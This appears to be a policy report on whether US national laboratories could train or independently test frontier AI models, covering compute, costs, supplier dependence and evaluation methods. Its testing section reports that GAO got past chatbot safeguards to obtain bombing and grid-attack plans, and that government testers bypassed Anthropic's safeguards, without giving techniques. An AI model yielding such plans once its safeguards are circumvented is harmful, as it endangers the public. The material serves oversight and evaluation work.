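If Argonne builds Solstice with 100,000 Blackwell chips and gives the whole machine to one model for 90 days, it could train that model with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip can do 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so together they can do 2.25 × 10²⁰. In practice they achieve perhaps 35 per cent of this, or 7.9 × 10¹⁹, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Multiplying that rate by the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days gives the total.

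The speed per chip agrees with Nvidia's announcement after adjusting for how Nvidia measures speed. Dividing 2,200 exaflops by 110,000 chips gives 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second each, which is almost nine times higher, but Nvidia's figure is for 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips half of the multiplications. Removing the shortcut halves the speed, and going from 4 to 8 bits and then from 8 to 16 halves it twice more. That leaves 2.5 × 10¹⁵, close to the 2.25 × 10¹⁵ of the slower versions of the chip.

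Utilisation of 35 per cent is also reasonable. Oak Ridge researchers achieved between 32 and 38 per cent in tests on Frontier in 2023, with models of 22 billion to a trillion weights, though they used no more than 3,072 of its chips. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips. Nobody at a national laboratory has tried training a model on 100,000 chips, and utilisation usually falls as the number of chips rises.

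The same assumptions give these results for the other machines, using the chip makers' 16-bit ratings:

| Machine | Chips | Speed of each chip (FLOP per second) | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 38,000 | 0.38 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Equinox | 10,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Lux | 10,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 0.98 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Aurora | 64,000 | 0.84 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
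| Solstice with Blackwell | 100,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Solstice with Rubin | 100,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

Public machines could therefore have trained some well-known models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Frontier could do that in about 45 days. Belfield put the largest run of any kind at about 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2024, which Aurora or El Capitan could in theory match. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a large xAI model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which only Solstice could match in 90 days.

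Estimates of the computing used to train the models of late 2026 are rough, because the leading companies don't publish their training totals. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in the computing used for notable models. If the largest training run has grown fourfold each year since GPT-4, it would now take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. An estimate based on power capacity gives a similar figure. A 946-megawatt campus could power 470,000 to 630,000 Blackwell chips at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, and in 90 days they would perform 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

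By this estimate, Solstice would reach about a sixth of frontier computing with Blackwell chips and a little over a quarter with Rubin. The estimate could easily be too high, since the best model isn't always the one that took the most computing. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Having a sixth of the computing would put a public developer roughly 15 months behind at the same rate of growth, if everything else were equal, but would not make its model only a sixth as good.

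### What else a frontier model needs

The calculation covers only one successful run. Developers first train dozens of smaller models to choose the design, the mixture of text and the settings, and they sometimes abandon a large run that goes wrong. Hardware also fails. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, Solstice would stop about every half hour, and its engineers would need software that could restart the run within minutes.

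After the main run, developers train the model further using reinforcement learning. The model attempts a very large number of problems, such as programming tasks, and a program adjusts its weights to favour whatever led to correct answers. Much of recent models' ability to act as agents comes from this stage. It uses chips less efficiently than training on existing text does, because the model has to generate every attempt one word or part of a word at a time. Developers must also build the problems and the software that marks the answers.

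DOE would have trouble getting enough text to train a frontier model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and a common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per weight. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then suit a model with about 2.3 trillion weights and 45 trillion tokens of text. DOE has scientific data that no company owns, but far less general writing than this. One open model described in gentic.news's report on DOE and Nvidia was trained on 1.5 million physics papers. If the average paper has 10,000 tokens, that is 15 billion tokens, or one three-thousandth of what is needed. DOE would have to collect the rest from the web or buy it, as companies do.

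Few people have led a training run at frontier scale, and most of them work for AI companies. The contractors that run the laboratories can pay more than a federal agency could, but they would still compete with employers that offer equity. DOE does have many people who know how to keep very large computers running, which frontier training also requires.

The run would take computer time away from scientists. Using all of Frontier for 90 days would take a quarter of its annual hours, which is most of the 30 per cent that DOE allocates through its own competition. DOE could probably justify using those hours, because its budget request describes the competition as a way to meet "urgent national emergencies and priorities". But researchers already request five times as many hours as the competition offers, and three times as many as INCITE offers. At NERSC, which serves more than 11,000 users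 a year, requests exceed capacity by three to 10 times.

A training run on Frontier or Aurora would therefore displace a lot of good research and still produce a model far smaller than the best commercial ones. El Capitan's time is reserved for the weapons programme. Argonne could plan for AI training on Solstice from the beginning, but it also wants outside partners to reserve and pay for time at the new centre, and they may not want to give up that time for three months.

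### Models that public bodies have trained

The best example so far of a large public model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, using up to 4,096 of the more than 10,000 Nvidia chips in Alps, a public supercomputer. Anyone can download the weights and examine how the team assembled the training data, which is rarely possible with a commercial model.

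The larger version of Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operations rule, a third of the estimate for GPT-4 and 1 per cent of the Solstice calculation. Its developers reported that it matched or beat open-weight models of similar size on some multilingual tests. It did not match the best commercial models at mathematics or programming. Apertus shows that a public team can manage the whole process, from collecting text to releasing a usable model, on a government's computer. It is much weaker evidence that such a team could train a frontier model, which would need at least a hundred times as much computing.

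Argonne National Laboratory's own project, AuroraGPT, trains language models for science on Aurora. Its early models had about 7 billion weights, a tenth as many as the larger Apertus model. They gave Argonne's staff practice in training on Intel's chips, which few AI developers use. In its plans for Equinox and Solstice, Argonne promises to train "new frontier models" for open science, and DOE's budget request also refers to frontier models "for science and energy". These planned models may be the best in their fields without being frontier models in the usual, general-purpose sense.

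UK-LLM, a British project led by University College London, has used Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, to teach Welsh to models from Nvidia's open Nemotron family. The team avoided nearly all of the computing by starting from weights that Nvidia had already trained, but the result depends on Nvidia's choices of data and design. On the same assumptions as before, Isambard-AI would yield about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a little less than GPT-4 took, so it could support a larger effort to train a model from scratch.

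Adapting someone else's model is common in DOE's laboratories too. Finkel describes ChatHPC, a set of programming assistants that a team led from Oak Ridge made from Code Llama, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. The team needed only two Nvidia chips, a few minutes of training for each assistant and some kilobytes of examples. Finkel reports that the assistants were up to 90 per cent more trustworthy than models from OpenAI and Meta at their specific tasks. Such good results from so little computing help to explain why most laboratory scientists have no reason to train a frontier model themselves.

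### What a public frontier model would cost

The three main ways a government could pay for a frontier model are leaving the work to companies, running a national project, and sharing the cost with allies. There is no reliable price for a complete public model, including staff and data, but the cost of the computers gives a lower limit.

| Kind of project | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Colossus in March 2025 | $7 billion for hardware (estimate) |
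| Private | Stargate, a programme of AI data centres | $500 billion (announced) |
| National | El Capitan | $600 million |
| National with company money | Lux and Discovery | $1 billion |
| National site, mostly private money | First phase of Argonne's centre | At least $6 billion |
| Allied, proposed | Computing for the largest run possible by 2030 | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

Belfield calculates that by 2030 companies or governments could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, using tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, and they think the power will be the hardest part to obtain. Both forecasts assume that recent trends will continue for several more years, which is uncertain.

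Belfield favours the allied project, led by the United States and run as a partnership with companies. He thinks it could be safer, more legitimate and less adversarial than a race between large companies or a purely national programme. Sharing the cost would help, but several governments would have to agree on where to put the machine, who could use the model and what to do if it seemed dangerous. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

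For most countries, a national project to train a frontier model is close to hopeless. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity* that the cost of keeping up with the best models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power. They advise smaller states, which cannot train models at the leaders' pace, to concentrate on running and controlling them. The United States is one of the two countries, so it does not face the same shortage of chips and expertise at home, but companies own most of what its government would need.

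A single training run would cost less than the machine. Running a hundred thousand chips for 90 days takes 216 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost the government about $650 million, slightly more than El Capitan cost. Trial runs, reinforcement learning, data and salaries might multiply that several times. Congress could afford it, but the run alone would use more than half of the annual budget of DOE's scientific computing programme, about $1.1 billion. The first phase of Argonne's centre would take more than five years of that budget, which is presumably why Argonne is looking for private investors.

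Delay adds to the cost. The speed of the leading AI machines doubles every nine months, so it quadruples in the 18 months that Argonne allows for its first phase. A public computer designed to match the best company machine at the time of the order would have a quarter of the leader's speed when it opened. To avoid that, DOE would have to order a machine four times as fast as any company had at the time, and then order another soon afterwards.

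## How much do the laboratories depend on AI companies and chip makers?

The laboratories have their own sites, very large computers and thousands of experts, but they depend on companies for their chips and for every frontier model they use. The dependence on models matters more than the dependence on chips for officials who want to know how dangerous one of those models is. The table gives answers to the seven questions for late 2026.

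| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the building? | Mostly DOE | Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and Lux are all on DOE sites, but Argonne wants private money for its next computing centre |
| Who makes the chips? | Companies | All the large machines use chips from AMD, Nvidia or Intel |
| Who writes the software? | Both | The weapons laboratories develop El Capitan's operating system, while Argonne plans to train models with Nvidia's tools |
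| Who holds the weights? | Mostly companies | Livermore took Anthropic's Claude as an online service, but Los Alamos runs an OpenAI model on its own computer |
| Who supplies the data? | Both | The laboratories hold scientific and weapons data, and the companies hold the text that trained their models |
| Who employs the experts? | Mostly the laboratories' contractors | AMD's staff will help its partners use Lux, and other companies have pledged scientific expertise |
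| Who can refuse access? | Companies and the President | In 2026 the President told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |

### Buying a computer and sharing one

When DOE buys a supercomputer in the ordinary way, companies bid for the contract, and the government pays the winner and owns the machine. NNSA bought El Capitan this way for $600 million, and its laboratories can use it until they retire it. Oak Ridge will get Discovery through the same kind of competitive purchase, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025).

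Lux, the other new machine at Oak Ridge, is the first example of a different model, in which DOE and a company both invest and share the computing time. OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs Frontier, also operates Lux for DOE. Half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. AMD and other paying users get the other half, for projects lasting six months to five years. AMD will use some of this time to develop and test its own products and offer some to partners it brings in.

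A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, the equivalent of running about 40 nodes continuously. The paid half therefore has room for at most five such partners at once, even if AMD uses none of it.

| Machine | Who pays | Who owns it | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | NNSA | The government | The weapons laboratories, for the life of the machine |
| Discovery | DOE | The government | Researchers DOE chooses, from 2028 |
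| Joule 3 | DOE, through a lease | The lessor | The National Energy Technology Laboratory, for four years |
| Lux | DOE and AMD | Not announced | Half for Genesis, half for AMD and other paying users |
| Equinox and Solstice | DOE and companies | Not announced | Government and industry, in shares not yet announced |

The lease on Joule 3 appears in the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which asks for $6 million to continue it.

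It is hard to tell how much public money has gone into the shared machines. Zhang (2025), in *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*, noted that the announcements did not give the companies' share, and the laboratories' spokespeople gave no further details. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal* repeated a Reuters report that the companies would pay for the hardware and software of both Oak Ridge machines and the laboratory would host them. That can't be right for Discovery, which DOE is buying, and it probably overstates what AMD is paying for Lux. As Lockwood understands it, AMD will buy time on Lux from the laboratory at roughly what it costs to provide.

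DOE also expects taxpayers to pay much of the cost of the shared machines. The $1.2 billion it requested for the new AI and quantum office would help acquire and run supercomputers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

The terms at Argonne are vaguer. The laboratory describes "shared investments and shared computing power" with Nvidia and Oracle, without saying who will own Equinox and Solstice or how long the sharing will last. Oracle also agreed to give DOE's researchers immediate access to other Nvidia chips through its cloud service. Lockwood thinks Equinox may be an Oracle "dedicated region", in which Oracle installs and runs its own cloud equipment in a customer's building. If he is right, DOE would own the building but not the computer inside it. But he thought the same of Lux, and all references to Oracle disappeared from the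 plans for that machine around early 2026.

Lux also has fewer GPUs than earlier accounts reported, with OLCF listing a little over 4,000 instead of roughly 10,000. This reduces the compute Lux could deliver in a 90-day training run from about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁵, and makes it about 30 per cent slower than Frontier at 16-bit precision instead of 70 per cent faster.

Even a small share of Lux is enough to test a model. Each node has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in total. If every weight takes one byte, a model with a trillion weights needs one terabyte, so it would fit on a single node. Genesis's half of Lux is equivalent to about 200 nodes running all year. Security is a bigger obstacle than having to share time on the machine, because Lux is cleared for export-controlled data but not for classified data. Testers would need another computer to ask a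 model secret questions about weapon design.

### Buying chips from companies with bigger customers

DOE used to influence chip design through its purchases, but Lockwood (2024) explains in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt* that it no longer spends enough to do so. Nvidia had recently disclosed that four customers provided almost half of its revenue in one quarter, and they bought more than DOE's science and weapons computing programmes could afford. Lockwood advised the department to follow the AI industry as closely as it could by using the same model designs and kinds of arithmetic.

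That advice is sensible for getting good machines cheaply, but following it brings in more of the suppliers' software. Argonne plans to train models on its new machines with Nvidia's Megatron-Core and run them with Nvidia's TensorRT. Megatron-Core is open source, so the laboratory's staff can inspect and change it, but it relies on lower layers of Nvidia software that they can't. Lux uses two widely available open-source programs, Slurm and Kubernetes, to schedule its work.

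### Whose models run inside the laboratories?

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. That July, Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to its staff of about 10,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said his company was the first frontier developer to put models into the national laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*.

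In December 2025 DOE signed memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations to work on Genesis, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Such memoranda describe how the two sides intend to cooperate and aren't usually binding. The mission now routinely uses company models. Through the American Science Cloud, 342 organisations are getting access to a platform that offers foundation models, commercial software and DOE's supercomputers, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

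Livermore and Los Alamos got their models in different ways. Livermore uses an online service, so its scientists send questions to a model that runs in a data centre outside the laboratory, and the weights stay there. The company can replace the model with a new version overnight, so a tester who repeats last week's test may be testing a different model.

A model running on Venado has to be in the machine's own memory, so its weights must be at Los Alamos. If Venado is on a classified network with no connection to the internet, OpenAI can't switch off or alter that copy remotely. Testers could then repeat a test many times on the same version of the model without OpenAI seeing their questions.

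Having the files in the building doesn't give the laboratory full control of them. A licence may forbid staff to retrain the model, reverse-engineer it or publish what they find, and encryption can keep them from reading the weights directly. The copy also becomes outdated. Los Alamos needs OpenAI's agreement each time it wants a newer model, and the newest is usually the one that worries officials.

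The laboratories can retrain an open-weight model themselves, remove its safeguards and measure what it can then do. This gives them real independence, but the leading American companies do not release the weights of their best models.

### What a $2.4 billion pledge buys

The Genesis Mission Consortium coordinates much of the companies' involvement. DOE set it up in February 2026 to match members with one another, help them apply for funding and arrange agreements between them, according to its *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). TechWerx, part of the non-profit RTI International, administers it. By July the consortium included all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations.

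In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. Some of the $2.4 billion may have been included in the more than $800 million that DOE announced from the consortium's members in July.

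The pledge is large compared with DOE's own AI spending. According to the department's budget documents, Congress gave DOE $889 million for AI in fiscal 2026, excluding one research agency whose share was still undecided. OpenAI's part of the pledge alone is more than a fifth of that. For 2027, DOE requested almost $2 billion, including $1.2 billion for the new office. Without that office, its AI spending would fall to $769 million.

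A laboratory can spend a computing credit only with the company that issued it, on services whose prices the company sets, and usually before an expiry date. The company can value the credit at full list price even though the service costs less to provide. The company may also gain a customer, since scientists who have built their work around its tools will want to keep them when the credit runs out.

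At $3 an hour per chip, $600 million in credits, the price of El Capitan, would give a laboratory the use of about 23,000 chips for a year, but the laboratory wouldn't own them. El Capitan has 44,000 chips and has been in use since 2024. NNSA has to pay for its electricity and staff, which a rental price includes, but the laboratories can still use the machine if a supplier changes its prices or stops providing its service. Credits are better for a short burst of work, or for trying a model that DOE can't buy.

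Genesis also encourages scientists to find company partners. Large teams applying to the $293 million competition had to have one, and Wilkinson writes that the 278 winning teams included more companies than universities, laboratories or non-profits. One of the consortium's working groups develops and validates models. Company engineers are well suited to this work, but their involvement means suppliers may help decide how DOE checks the models they supply.

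### When the government cut off a supplier

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 showed that federal agencies can lose access to a supplier's AI when the supplier and the government disagree about how it may be used. Anthropic's terms did not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted use for every lawful purpose and set a deadline in late February. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. He gave them six months to phase it out.

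The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, effective immediately (Fortune, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher thought the government had never used this law against an American company before, according to TechInformed.

Hegseth went further on social media, saying that no contractor doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that rule could have affected the laboratories through the organisations that run them. For example, a subsidiary of Honeywell, a large defence contractor, operates Sandia.

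The President's order required the laboratories to stop using Claude by late August. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and every use of the company's technology, but did not name anything the laboratories had already stopped using. The review covered the service for Livermore's staff and a tool that NNSA and Anthropic had started building in 2025 to detect people seeking nuclear weapons knowledge for harmful purposes.

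The Pentagon had more to lose at first. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). OpenAI quickly agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The weapons laboratories also had an obvious substitute for Claude, since they already had an OpenAI model on Venado.

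On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and the President's order, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under another law. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully. By October Anthropic was contributing to the Genesis consortium, so DOE and the company were working together again on science, whatever the laboratories had stopped using.

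The dispute suggests that the laboratories can replace a supplier fairly easily when they want a model to write code or summarise papers, because several companies sell models that do this well. But a laboratory that needs to find out whether Claude is dangerous can't test an OpenAI model instead. Anthropic went on selling Claude to the public during the dispute, and if the laboratories had lost access to it, officials would have known less about a model that millions of people were still using.

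The government itself also cut off this supplier, Anthropic, over a disagreement unrelated to how well the laboratories could test the model. Anthropic had offered to keep its models available for as long as necessary during any transition. A government can therefore lose the ability to examine a model even when the developer is willing to cooperate.

To reduce the military's dependence on any one company, the President told the national security agencies in a June memorandum to use AI from many suppliers, and to write contracts that prevent any company from blocking, disabling or materially changing a system they rely on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes these terms. Such a clause would protect a laboratory's use of a model it already has, especially if the laboratory also has the weights and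 doesn't have to sue to keep the model running, but it would not give the laboratory the company's next model.

The memorandum also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. That might make suppliers more obedient, but an agency that ended a contract could lose access to a model it needed to test.

### DOE's case for partnership

DOE's main argument for sharing machines with companies is that joint investment can cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer from years to months. Lux partly supports this. It opened about a year after DOE announced it, several months late, while Discovery, announced the same day, is not due until 2028. But AMD was already making the chips for Lux, while Discovery needs chips that had not yet been released. An ordinary purchase of existing chips might have been nearly as quick.

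The second argument is cost. Companies are paying for part of Lux, and Argonne could not build a centre with 100,000 GPUs from DOE's regular computing budget. In return, DOE gives up half the time on Lux and an unknown share at Argonne. That seems a reasonable bargain for science, because researchers get time on large new machines they would not otherwise have.

Access to the best models is probably the strongest argument that the laboratories depend on AI companies. In Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, Gil describes an exchange in which the companies bring frontier models, scale and speed, and the laboratories bring expert knowledge, scientific data and facilities such as particle accelerators that no company could replicate. DOE wants to adapt frontier models until they are as good at physics and chemistry as they are at language and code. It can't train comparable models itself,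 so without the companies its scientists would have to work with weaker ones.

All three arguments are about doing more science sooner, so they are much less convincing when a laboratory has to evaluate one of its partners.

### Which dependencies matter for judging a supplier?

Of the ways the laboratories depend on these companies, buying chips matters least. The AMD chips in El Capitan perform the same arithmetic whatever a test's result, and AMD can't see the result. Chip makers do have an interest in the results. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would sell fewer chips if governments held back new models. But neither chip maker has a practical way to influence a test on a machine that the government already runs.

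Sharing a computer is a minor problem for testing, as long as DOE keeps enough time for itself and controls who can see the work. If a cloud company runs the machine, its staff might be able to observe or interrupt a test, and Oracle, Google and Microsoft all have business interests in AI models. DOE would do better to run sensitive tests on machines its own laboratories operate, such as El Capitan and Venado.

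Depending on the developer for the model is much more serious, because the developer decides which version testers get, how long they have it and whether they can retrain it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer may also see the test questions and train the next version to pass. A laboratory that has a copy of the weights avoids most of these problems, but only if its licence lets it test freely and tell officials the results.

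The laboratories' own staff can write and grade many tests without the developer's help, but they may still need the company's engineers for elicitation. The June memorandum proposes a reserve of AI specialists from private companies who would help the government when needed, which would increase the use of company staff. These specialists could be very useful, but they should not test their own employers' models.

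The effect of companies' financial support is harder to assess. If OpenAI gives a laboratory's scientists free tools, the laboratory's director has some reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI. Nothing suggests that a director has softened a finding for this reason, and support from 11 companies gives each of them less influence than a single donor would have. But a laboratory that tests a model while relying partly on credits from the model's maker comes close to the kind of conflict of interest that federal purchasing rules forbid. DOE could reduce the problem by paying for safety tests entirely from public funds and assigning them to staff who don't work on the consortium's projects.

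DOE can also bargain with the laboratories' data and facilities. If Gil is right that the companies can't replicate them, the department could ask for more than tools and credits in return. It could require each developer that joins Genesis to give a weapons laboratory a copy of its newest model before release, with permission to retrain it and report the results to officials. Some companies might refuse, since a stolen copy would be worth billions of dollars to a rival. The weapons laboratories could reasonably answer that they have protected more dangerous secrets for 80 years, although Los Alamos hasn't always protected them well.

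## What can the laboratories test without a company's cooperation?

The laboratories can test any open-weight model as thoroughly as they like, and they can test a company's public chatbot as any customer can. They need the company's permission to examine a closed model before its release or with its safeguards off. They have enough computing power for this work, because even a large evaluation takes a tiny fraction of the computation in a training run.

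### An evaluation, step by step

In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI began working on an experiment to test whether a chatbot could help untrained people do laboratory biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in enough detail to show how an evaluation works and where a company can limit the result.

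Testers begin by choosing a harm and imagining who might cause it. The Los Alamos team imagined someone with no scientific training who can find instructions online but lacks the skill to carry them out. A company could influence this choice by paying for the work, but in this case the laboratory paid for it from its own research budget. A company can also keep quiet about a model's new ability, and then testers may not think to look for it.

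Next, testers write safe tasks that resemble the harmful activity. In one such task at Los Alamos, volunteers had three days to make laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Testers try to keep the tasks secret so that no company can train its model on them. CAISI and Scale AI, a contractor, did this with 600 chemistry questions and released the results in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The roughly 30 models they tested were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about two-thirds of the time. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also opened a platform in July that grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). However, a question may not stay secret once testers put it to a closed model.

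A company has the most power when testers need to obtain its model. OpenAI gave Los Alamos access to ChatGPT, and two of its employees provided technical help. OpenAI also explained how its models work, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). OpenAI could have refused or set conditions. The final experiment used o1, which was about a year old when the results came out.

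Test results also depend on elicitation, or how well testers draw out what a model can do. The team started with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but the volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. These problems largely went away when the researchers switched to o1, which worked in text and could search the web at length. If they had tested only the talking version, they would have underestimated what OpenAI's models could do. A company can weaken elicitation by withholding tools, limiting use or leaving safeguards on.

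Scoring was straightforward at Los Alamos, where researchers checked whether bacteria grew overnight and used a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, to see whether the bacteria had made proinsulin. OpenAI had no influence over either measurement. In many other evaluations, testers use a second AI model to grade the answers, so the company that sells that model affects the scores.

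Testers also need to know how well people do without the model. Five of the ten volunteers had o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with o1 and one without it finished the work. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without, and the mass spectrometer confirmed proinsulin for three and two of them, respectively. A company can do little to affect this comparison directly, but search engines now put AI answers above their ordinary results, which makes it harder to find a group that isn't using AI.

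The last step is to state the uncertainty, which was very large here. If o1 made no difference, dividing the same ten people at random would still put at least three of the five confirmed successes in the o1 group half the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot and do not treat the difference as statistically significant. A company could hide such uncertainty if its agreement with the testers let it decide what they publish.

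Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a larger laboratory trial, in which models from mid-2025 helped novices less than many experts had predicted. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that such a trial takes weeks to months, which is too long to repeat for every new model. They recommend running a few large experiments to learn where AI helps people most, and then writing automated tests for those areas.

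### Four kinds of access

What testers can learn depends heavily on how much of the model they have.

| Access | What testers can find out | What they still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Whether a customer can get harmful help today | What the model could do without its safeguards, or what the next model can do |
| Early access with safeguards removed | What the model can do before the public gets it | What it could do after an attacker retrained it |
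| Full weights | What retraining adds, and what happens inside the model as it works | Why the model learned to behave as it does |
| Records of training | Which examples and rewards shaped the model, and whether it had seen the test questions | How the finished model behaves, unless they also have the model |

A public service can differ greatly from its underlying model. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1, the public form, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. A laboratory that tested only Fable on those tasks would learn how well the safeguards work, but it could infer almost nothing about the model's ability from a low score.

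Officials need to know how well a model's safeguards work, because these limit what customers can do with it now, and what the model can do without them, because someone could steal the weights or get around the safeguards. Early access to the model without safeguards is the quickest way to measure its underlying ability. It is also the only kind of access that gives officials time to act before a release without requiring the company to hand over its files.

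Deeper access also helps testers find weaknesses in safeguards. CyberScoop reported that government testers in the United States and Britain found a way around Anthropic's safeguards so serious that the company rebuilt the system instead of patching it. Anthropic concluded that giving such testers more access could help them find more sophisticated flaws. This is the company's own account of its cooperation, but in it the company admits that outsiders found a flaw its staff had missed.

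Los Alamos already has something close to full weights for the OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer, which moved to a classified network in 2025, according to NNSA (2025). Whether its agreement with OpenAI lets it retrain the models and test them for danger is not public.

Training records are the hardest to get. They include the text and problems the model was trained on, the rewards it received and copies of its weights from different stages of training. They would show a competitor how to build the model, so companies guard them closely. Even developers who publish their weights rarely publish all these records. The Swiss team behind Apertus is an exception for training data, but its model is too weak for testers to learn much from it about frontier models.

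### Tests that needed no permission

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the four most popular chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies. Its staff used Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini as customers would. They asked two for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electricity grid. Each chatbot produced a workable plan in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

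In every case, the requests triggered the chatbot's safeguards and GAO got around them with common techniques. It then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The companies generally responded that they would keep improving their safety measures.

This is strong evidence that the safeguards on public chatbots were inadequate in early 2026, but weaker evidence that the chatbots make attacks more likely. GAO's summary of the test does not describe a comparison group that planned the same attacks with only a search engine, so it is hard to know how much the chatbots added. The test also used only one scenario for each chatbot. A national laboratory could repeat it with many more scenarios and a comparison group, though a company that noticed could suspend the laboratory's accounts.

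Open-weight models allow much more thorough tests. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) covering hacking, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

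CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public questions. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. So the disagreement probably came from the choice of tests, which is a good reason for a government to have its own tests.

To compare models, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and assumes that

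probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It then finds the scores that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times higher. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50 per cent chance of solving a question, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93 per cent.

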